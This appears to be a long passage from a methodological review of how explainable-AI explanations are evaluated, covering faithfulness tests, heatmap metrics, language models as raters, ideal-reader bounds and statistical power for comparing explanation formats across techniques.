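Other tests start from the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues also turned the stated reasons into a new input and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. By this test, 23% to 40% of explanations were unfaithful on one collection but fewer than 10% on another, a much wider relative gap than in the insertion test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the explanation to support a different answer, then checks whether the prediction changes with it.

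### Why the scores have no common scale

A deletion score of 0.57 for a heatmap and an omission rate of 57% for a text measure different things. The deletion score is the average fall in the model's output and measures how much the highlighted parts matter. The omission rate is the share of cases in which the text leaves out something that mattered. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether the heatmap or the text is more faithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out a similar difference among tests for text, some of which give a yes-or-no result and others a degree.

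Using the same test for both formats doesn't easily solve this. A text generator with random weights writes gibberish, so its explanations would change completely and pass the randomisation test, however unfaithful they were before. If researchers randomised only the classifier in the chest X-ray system of Kayser and colleagues, the generator would write a sentence to fit each new prediction. The text would change and pass the test again, even though it never described how the classifier reached its prediction.

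The insertion test looks more promising. Researchers could add the small marker found on portable X-rays to an image, see whether the AI's diagnosis changes, and check whether the heatmap highlights the marker or the text mentions it. But they would have to decide how strongly the heatmap must colour the marker to count as highlighting it. With a low threshold, a heatmap that is slightly coloured all over would always pass, whereas a sentence can mention only a few things.

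Forward simulation does provide a common scale. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses language models as the test-takers. They predict how another model will answer variations of a question, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. The score is the gain in correct predictions:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without explanation}$$

Heatmaps could be scored in the same unit, much as Gu and colleagues scored images and sentences for features of vision models. The result would then depend on how well the test-taker reads each format, and a language model may read heatmaps better or worse than people do.

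### Automatic heatmap scores and human accuracy

High automatic scores would still be useful if they predicted how well people do. Nguyen and colleagues, who compared heatmaps with similar photographs, checked this for three common scores. All three compare the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object:

- The Pointing Game checks whether the heatmap's brightest point is inside the box.
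- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the highlighted region and the box share by the total area they cover.
- Weakly supervised localisation counts a heatmap as correct if a box drawn around its highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the human box.

The researchers calculated these scores for 150 correctly labelled photographs from each of the two collections and correlated them with how often people had correctly judged each photograph's label. For Grad-CAM on general ImageNet photographs, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dog photographs, and for extremal perturbation on both collections, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

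The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of heatmap, so the human accuracy for a single photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. If the photographs' real success rates varied around 75% with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a score that matched those rates perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the averages of two people. Correcting for this could raise a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.37, but it would barely change the ones near zero.

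The weak link is unsurprising because people could see the photograph itself, so they often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object. These scores also measure whether a heatmap finds the object, not whether it is faithful to the classifier, so the result isn't direct evidence about deletion scores. Because the photographs were all correctly labelled, the result also doesn't show whether better heatmaps help people notice errors.

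### Language models as judges

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to rate explanations of predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer will cancel a phone contract. The explanations came from five techniques. Besides SHAP and LIME, these were:

- DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would alter the prediction
- partial dependence plots, which show how the prediction varies with one feature
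- permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy the model loses when one feature's values are shuffled

GPT-5.4 played the role of a machine learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness.

The researchers presented every technique except DiCE both as text alone and as text with a plot. GPT-5.4 gave text with a plot higher average ratings on all eight dimensions. The ratings under the two formats were still strongly correlated, with rank correlations of .957 for LIME, .939 for SHAP, .909 for permutation importance and .885 for partial dependence plots.

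Both can be true because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings. These invented ratings are for explanations of three models:

| Model explained | Text | Text and plot |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Random forest | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Neural network | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Adding a plot raises every rating, but the order stays the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1.

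The high correlations suggest that relative results carry over from text alone to text with a plot. If an explanation of 100 features gets lower ratings than one of 20 features when both are shown as text, it will probably also get lower ratings when both include a plot. The ratings themselves don't carry over, because the averages are higher with a plot. A researcher who compared ratings of text from one study with ratings of text and a plot from another could mistake the effect of the plot for a better technique.

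The correlations don't show that the ranking of techniques carries over, because the researchers calculated them separately for each technique. If adding a plot raised all of SHAP's ratings by 0.1 and all of LIME's by 0.7, both correlations would be perfect, but LIME could overtake SHAP.

The correlations may also have little to do with the explanations. The paper doesn't specify which ratings it paired. If the pairs covered different dimensions, any explanation that is easier to read than to act on would help raise the correlation. With text alone, the average rating was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. Covering different roles would have a similar effect, since GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings as an end user than as a developer.

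The study tested the plot only alongside the text, so it can't show what happens when a chart replaces a sentence.

### How the ratings compare with other evidence

The 48 human participants rated six explanations of a prediction about one customer. Four were text alone, and two were SHAP explanations with a plot. The main comparison between human and GPT-5.4 ratings used only the four texts. The ratings covered eight dimensions per text, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings with a rank correlation of .693.

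This is encouraging, but the 32 pairs again mix dimensions. Within single dimensions, the correlations ranged from −.894 for actionability to 1.000 for perceived simplicity, each based on only four explanations. Human and GPT-5.4 ratings also differed by an average of 0.87 points, more than many of the differences between techniques. For faithfulness, for example, GPT-5.4 rated SHAP only 0.22 points above permutation importance.

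Participants rated SHAP explanations with and without a plot, but the paper does not report whether their ratings differed between the two formats. The finding that a plot raises ratings on all eight dimensions therefore comes from GPT-5.4 alone.

Other language models don't always agree with GPT-5.4. The researchers also gave the text-only explanations to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. For overall interpretability, the rank correlation was .673 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, .183 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral, and −.015 between Claude and Mistral. Using Mistral as the judge could lead to different conclusions about which explanations are easy to understand.

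The faithfulness ratings need particular caution because GPT-5.4 couldn't look inside the models. It saw the prediction, some of the data, the explanation and the name of the technique. Its ratings barely correlated with deletion scores for SHAP and LIME (−.127). Differences between techniques accounted for about 87% of the variation in rated faithfulness, so GPT-5.4 may partly have been rating SHAP's reputation. The ratings correlated strongly with stability (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), but the researchers note that this may just reflect SHAP's higher values on both.

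Even a language model that copied human ratings perfectly would replace only the weakest kind of user test. The clinicians in the chest X-ray study preferred text to heatmaps, although they accepted more wrong suggestions with text, so a model that copied their opinions would recommend text too. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace human evaluation. That seems reasonable for finding confusing or incomplete explanations, but not for predicting overreliance.

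### What an ideal reader could gain

*Explanations are a Means to an End* starts from decisions instead of opinions. It calculates how well an ideal reader would do, meaning one who knows exactly how often each piece of information goes with each answer and always makes the best decision. If $v$ is the information, $s$ the truth, $a$ the decision and $u(a,s)$ the value of that decision, the ideal reader's average result is

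$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big]$$

When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this is just the ideal reader's accuracy.

Suppose that 50 of 100 hotel reviews are fake. An AI highlights superlatives in 60 of them, of which 45 are fake, and place names in the other 40, of which 5 are fake. An ideal reader who saw only the type of highlight would call the first group fake and the second genuine, and would be right about 45 + 35 = 80 reviews. With the other invented figures added:

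| What the ideal reader knows | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only that half of the reviews are fake | 50 |
| What people decided without an explanation | 60 |
| The explanation | 80 |
| People's decisions and the explanation | 82 |
| The full text of the review | 95 |

The explanation is worth 30 points by itself and could add 22 points to what people already know. The most anyone could gain over people's own decisions is 35 points. If people improve by 8 points when they see the explanation, they are using only part of its value.

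An ideal reader, who extracts all the information in a text, gains nothing from an explanation that the AI computed from that text. Explanations can help people only because people miss some of that information.

The paper applies this method to an earlier experiment with real and fake hotel reviews. People's unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the information that an ideal reader could use, so there was plenty of room to improve. By the paper's figures, an ideal reader could add roughly 10 points to those decisions with similar reviews and 15 points with LIME heatmaps. The actual gains were:

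| Explanation | Gain in people's accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two example reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |

People gained nearly as much from the random heatmaps, which highlighted words picked by chance, as from the real LIME heatmaps. Most of the benefit of the LIME heatmaps may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted. Perhaps highlights of any kind made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often, but the reanalysis can't show which.

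The estimates of what an ideal reader could gain are also uncertain because the researchers had to recreate the explanations that people saw, which were missing from the original data.

### What the calculation can rule out

The calculation is most useful for identifying tasks where explanations can't help much. If people are right 93% of the time without help, and an ideal reader with all the information would be right 95% of the time, no explanation in any format can add more than about 2 percentage points. Researchers can then skip the user test or choose a harder task.

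A reanalysis of two experiments, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. People's accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The paper argues that the method would have predicted this, though its authors already knew the results.

A low value for the explanation itself is a weaker reason to skip a user test than a low limit for the whole task, because an explanation that adds no new information can still help by directing people to the right part of the input.

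Even the limit for the whole task is only an estimate when the inputs are long texts or images. Every photograph is different, so an ideal reader with a list of past cases would appear to know every answer. To avoid this, the researchers group similar inputs and treat each group as one. This loses details that real people might use, so people could do better than the estimated limit. Doctors may also know things about a patient that aren't in the data. The method can account for some of this by including doctors' unaided decisions, but then it still needs human participants.

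The calculation also can't compare formats. An ideal reader gets the same information from a SHAP bar chart as from a list of sentences with the same numbers, so both have the same value. But in the cancer-risk study by Rago and colleagues, members of the public rated their understanding about a point higher with sentences than with charts of the same values. The calculation can compare techniques, or show how much a sentence loses by leaving out numbers, but only a user test can show which format people read better.

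Real readers can also respond to extra information differently from ideal ones. In another test, readers used descriptions of features found by a sparse autoencoder to decide whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The ideal reader gained almost nothing from seeing more than three descriptions. Qwen3-14B, a language model that stood in for human auditors, gained nothing from one or two, 2 points from three and 4 points from five.

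Finally, the reanalysis of the hotel and product reviews reports only average accuracy, which can hide overreliance.

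## Testing whether a result carries over between techniques

The cancer-risk study in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* couldn't show whether the benefit of sentences carries over from Occlusion-1 to SHAP, because no participant saw SHAP values as sentences. Testing this directly means showing people every technique in every format and checking whether the effect of the format depends on the technique.

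### Three techniques, each as a chart and as text

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis, reports an experiment of this kind. It used three techniques that normally come in different formats, and gave each one both a chart and a bulleted list:

| Technique | What the explanation states | What the chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME) | How far each fact about a person pushed the prediction | A bar for each fact, pointing towards one end of the scale or the other |
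| Rule (Anchors) | Conditions that together are enough for this prediction | Stacked bars for the confidence that each condition adds |
| Counterfactual (Growing Fields) | Changes to the person that would have led to a different prediction | Stacked bars for how far each change shifts the prediction |

For one person the AI classified as obese, the rule started with a family history of obesity, which gave the prediction 50% confidence. An age between 23 and 26 raised this to 71%, and a lack of physical activity raised it to 90%.

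The 280 online participants either sorted people into four weight categories or judged how likely American defendants were to reoffend. Each task had 140 participants, with 20 in each of the six combinations of technique and format and 20 who got no explanation. Everyone judged four people, saw the AI's prediction, ticked the facts they thought the AI had relied on, and could then change their own answer.

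Delaunay scored comprehension by comparing the facts participants ticked with those in the explanation. Precision is the share of ticked facts that were in the explanation, and recall is the share of facts in the explanation that the participant ticked. The technique affected precision in both tasks (p < 0.001), but the format had no detectable effect. In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with feature attributions. With counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than with no explanation.

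Part of that gap comes from the scoring. For one patient, the feature attribution included five facts, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Someone who ticked both facts in the counterfactual and two more that seemed relevant would score 50% for precision, even after reading the explanation correctly. Delaunay also suspects that people added facts from their own beliefs about obesity.

The recall results are the best evidence against carry-over. In the obesity task, people found more of the named facts with text than with charts when the explanation was a feature attribution or a rule, but fewer when it was a counterfactual (p < 0.01 for the dependence on technique). A designer who had tested only rules would have wrongly chosen text for counterfactuals too. However, the reoffending task showed no such pattern.

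In the obesity task, charts raised people's confidence in their own answers more than text did (p < 0.01), with no sign that this effect depended on the technique. How often people switched to the AI's answer did depend on the combination of format and technique (p < 0.05). People switched more often with text than with charts when the explanations were counterfactuals, but less often when they were rules. This measure doesn't separate right from wrong AI outputs, so more switching could have been good or bad. The questionnaires on trust, understanding and satisfaction showed no differences.

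The thesis reports 18 tests of whether the effect of format depends on the technique, and only the two described above were significant. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, two or more would be significant about 23% of the time. Delaunay also tried only one chart design per technique, and few readers will have seen a counterfactual drawn as stacked bars. The reversal for recall is a good reason to doubt that a format's benefit carries over automatically, but the finding needs to be replicated.

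### One display for several heatmap techniques

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) varied the colours of heatmaps to test CUE, their model of how people perceive, comprehend and interpret an explanation. Each of 455 online participants saw heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME in three colour schemes, including Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants judged whether the AI had labelled each of 16 images correctly.

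Participants were correct 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and no colour scheme did significantly better than another. The 78 participants with a visual impairment were about as accurate as the others but were less confident and found the task harder.

Labarta and colleagues included three techniques so that any effect of colour wouldn't be specific to one of them. But they analysed all three together, which gives only an average effect. If a colour scheme raised accuracy by 5 points with Grad-CAM and lowered it by 5 points with LIME, the two effects would cancel out in the average. The low scores are also a problem, because colour can hardly matter in a task that people can't do with any of the heatmaps.

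In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues compared two heatmap techniques, Grad-CAM and XRAI. They hid all of each photograph except the region that one of the techniques had marked as most important to a network, then asked participants what the photograph showed. This was easy with Grad-CAM's regions for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, while the opposite was true of XRAI's regions. Participants' ratings followed the same pattern, as did the network's own classifications of the regions.

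The display was the same for both techniques, so the format can't have caused the reversal. Researchers would recommend Grad-CAM if they tested only landscapes, but XRAI if they tested only objects. Testing a result with a second technique is therefore not enough if both tests use only one kind of image.

### What people wrongly infer

Readers can form false beliefs from a true explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and BMI. For half the participants, the model was a decision tree. For the other half, it was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements.

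For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Format | Right about what it states | Right about what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall importance of each measurement | Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
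| Predictions as two measurements vary | Coloured plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | Sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Tree diagram, or equation and table | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, and people did worse than that on the open statements with every explanation except the counterfactual.

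People made different mistakes with different explanations. The bar chart showed how much BMI mattered to the model but not in which direction, yet people inferred that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. The coloured plot led people to think that its two measurements were the most influential, but the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

People who misread the bar chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who recognised the information was missing. A warning to "read explanations carefully" probably wouldn't help them much. A caption under the bar chart would need to mention direction, while one under the coloured plot would need to say how the two measurements were chosen.

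Xuan and colleagues showed each explanation in its usual format because they thought that putting all four in one format would make some of them worse. This makes the results more realistic than Delaunay's, but technique and format varied together. Each explanation also needed its own statements, and some may have been harder than others. The study shows that the four combinations of technique and format led to different misreadings, but not whether the technique or the format was responsible.

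### Comparing two effects

Researchers often test an explanation in two situations, find a significant effect in only one, and conclude that the effect doesn't carry over. This is a mistake, because the two effects may be nearly the same size. They need an interaction test, which checks whether the difference between the effects is larger than chance would explain.

Xuan and colleagues, for example, compared how well people recognised missing information with counterfactuals and with the model itself. The advantage of counterfactuals was statistically significant for decision trees (0.84 in log-odds, standard error 0.32) but not for logistic regression (0.26, standard error about 0.30). However, the difference between the two advantages was 0.58, with a standard error of 0.44 (p ≈ 0.19). The data are therefore compatible with an equal advantage for both models, and Xuan and colleagues correctly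 report no significant interaction.

Labarta and colleagues compared people with and without visual impairments separately for each colour scheme, and concluded that Cividis widened the gap in confidence. On a scale where 0 means no gap, the gap was 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with a common blue, white and red scheme. The difference is about 0.17, with a standard error of 0.16 by a rough calculation from the published p-values that treats the two results as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

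Delaunay likewise analysed the two tasks separately. Charts increased confidence significantly in the obesity task and had almost no effect in the reoffending task. If both estimates were equally precise, the evidence for a difference between the tasks would be borderline, with a p-value between 0.03 and 0.06 depending on whether the tiny effect in the reoffending task was positive or negative.

For two formats and two techniques, the interaction is

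$$\Delta=(T_A-C_A)-(T_B-C_B)$$

where $T_A$ is the average score with text for technique A, $C_A$ is the average with a chart, and $T_B$ and $C_B$ are the same for technique B. If text scores 6 points higher than a chart for technique A and 2 points higher for technique B, $\Delta$ is 4 points.

This is much harder to measure than a single effect, because four averages contribute random error instead of two. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points. To have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) at the 5% significance level, a study of one effect of size $\delta$ needs this many people in each of its two groups:

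$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a 3-point effect, $n$ is about 175 people per group, or 350 in total. For a 3-point difference between two effects, the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so each of the four groups needs about 350 people, or 1,400 in total.

Even that assumes the effects differ by the full 3 points, as when text helps by 3 points with one technique and not at all with the other. If text helped by 3 points with one technique and 1.5 points with the other, detecting the difference would take about 5,600 people. By the same formula, an experiment with 20 people per group, like Delaunay's, has 80% power only if two effects differ by about 12.5 points on this scale. The 16 non-significant interactions in Delaunay's experiment are therefore very weak evidence that formats work equally well for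 all three techniques.

Researchers need far fewer participants if everyone sees every combination, because each person's scores can then be compared across conditions. If a person's scores under different conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 175 people are enough to detect the 3-point interaction, instead of 1,400. The disadvantage is that people learn from one explanation how to read the next. Adding participants also doesn't make up for having too few cases, such as the 24 wrong suggestions in the X-ray study.

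Whether a result carries over can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 60% with one technique and from 90% to 93% with another. The gains are 10 and 3 percentage points, so the effect doesn't carry over in full. But in both cases the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 1.5, so an analysis in log-odds would find almost no interaction between explanation and technique. Researchers should decide beforehand which scale to use. Percentage points suit a hospital that wants to know how many more patients get the right diagnosis.

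### Showing that two effects are similar

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that a result carries over, because a study that is too small can also produce one. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that the effects are similar. Researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the effects. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can conclude at the 5% level that the effects are equivalent. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

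With a margin of 3 points either way, invented results might look like this:

| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.9 | The result carries over within the margin |
| 0.4 to 2.6 | The effects differ, but by too little to matter |
| −4 to 6 | The study can't tell |
| 3.5 to 8.5 | The result doesn't carry over |

A standard interaction test would be non-significant in both the first and third rows, although only the first row supports carry-over. With the same standard deviation of 10, showing equivalence within 3 points takes about 1,500 people in four groups, assuming the true difference is zero. A study of overreliance needs to show equivalence separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

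Researchers have to set the margin before they collect the data, or they can widen it until the result falls within it. The margin should also reflect what is at stake, since a difference of three points might matter little for house prices but a great deal for missed cancers.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, perceived understanding rose with the generated text for all seven techniques, which is evidence of carry-over. The interaction between the text and the scenario was not significant (p = .431), but this does not establish that the gains were equivalent. They ranged from 0.19 to 0.53, so the largest was nearly three times the smallest. Each technique also appeared in only one scenario, so a weak technique in an easy scenario could look the same as a strong technique in a hard one.

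### From tested techniques to untested ones

An interaction test compares the techniques in the study, but designers often want to know about a technique that nobody has tested. For that purpose, the number of techniques in the study matters as well as the number of people. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that "the use of only three XAI techniques restricts generalizability across other explanation methods."

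A calculation shows how severe this restriction is. Suppose researchers measure the advantage of text over a chart for three techniques, with so many participants that random error is negligible, and find 2, 4 and 6 points. Text wins every time, by 4 points on average. If techniques vary like random draws from a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth is

$$4\pm 4.30\times 2\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 4\pm 9.9$$

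or roughly −6 to 14 points. The 2 is the standard deviation of the three effects, and 4.30 is the multiplier for a sample of three. With ten techniques and the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to about −1 to 9. The assumption is crude, since a close relative of a tested technique is a safer bet than something entirely new, but consistent results from three techniques leave more uncertainty than they seem to.

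Few research groups have the resources to test ten techniques, so combining published studies is the obvious alternative. The reviews suggest this will be difficult. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), many experiments compare one type of explanation with none. Each measures the effect of one technique in one format. Comparing two such experiments on different techniques also means comparing different participants, different tasks and AIs with different error rates.

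*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that user studies mostly use text and graphics, but that researchers have seldom systematically examined how these studies present their explanations. Many of the studies still rely on static screenshots or prepared texts. Of the interfaces covered in *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), 95 were interactive and 47 were not. Someone who can change a patient's age and see how the prediction changes may learn that a bar chart doesn't show the direction of an effect. The misreadings that Xuan and colleagues found with static charts may therefore not all carry over to interactive ones.

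Studies also measure different things. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 user studies and reports that the field has no consensus on what to evaluate or how to define it. Most papers measure understanding, trust or performance, but reviewers can't average a gain in rated trust with a gain in diagnostic accuracy. The review also left out experiments with a simulated AI. In other fields, the same rule would exclude the maze and food-picture experiments, which are among the more carefully controlled, so a review's rules for including studies can change its conclusions.

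Averages hide variation even when studies measure the same thing. The non-significant average in the meta-analysis of 370 results, cited in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that helpful and harmful ones cancel out. If the true effects were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 27% of explanations would help by more than 3 points and another 27% would harm by more than 3. A designer would need to know which study features are associated with helpful explanations, which is hard to learn from studies that vary technique, format and task all at once.

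### Reasons to expect carry-over and reasons not to

The best argument that results carry over between techniques is that people bring the same perception and limited patience to every explanation. If overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes, anything that makes errors equally quick to spot should reduce it, whichever technique produced the explanation. Some results seem to depend on the format. For example, the word-length effect in highlighted text appeared with random scores, integrated gradients and SHAP, so changing only the technique is unlikely to remove it.

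Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps helped both factory workers and radiologists. This carry-over between settings is encouraging, but heatmaps computed with another technique may still fail to help.

A result may not carry over between techniques because their explanations differ in content. An Occlusion-1 value fits into a short, accurate sentence and a SHAP value doesn't, so users may prefer sentences for Occlusion-1 but misunderstand them for SHAP. Delaunay's reversal for recall and the different misreadings in the study by Xuan and colleagues also suggest that results may not carry over. Even the highlighting results carried over only in part, since the effect of neighbouring words changed when SHAP scores replaced random ones.

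Whether a result carries over to another technique depends on what causes it. An effect of word or sentence length should carry over to most techniques that produce similar highlights or sentences. Other effects depend on what the explanation shows. For example, doctors may reject a diagnosis because the heatmap highlights an implausible place, such as a shoulder. That effect carries over only if the new technique also highlights implausible places when the AI is wrong.

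Developers can check for such a cause before running a full experiment. A hospital that wants to replace Grad-CAM with a newer technique could take a hundred X-rays its classifier misread, produce both heatmaps for each, and ask radiologists who don't know which is which to mark the ones that look implausible. If they flag 40 of the Grad-CAM maps and only 10 of the new ones, doctors would lose most of the warnings they used to get, and the old result is unlikely to hold. If they flag 40 of each, the result might hold, and a test with doctors making real decisions is worth running.
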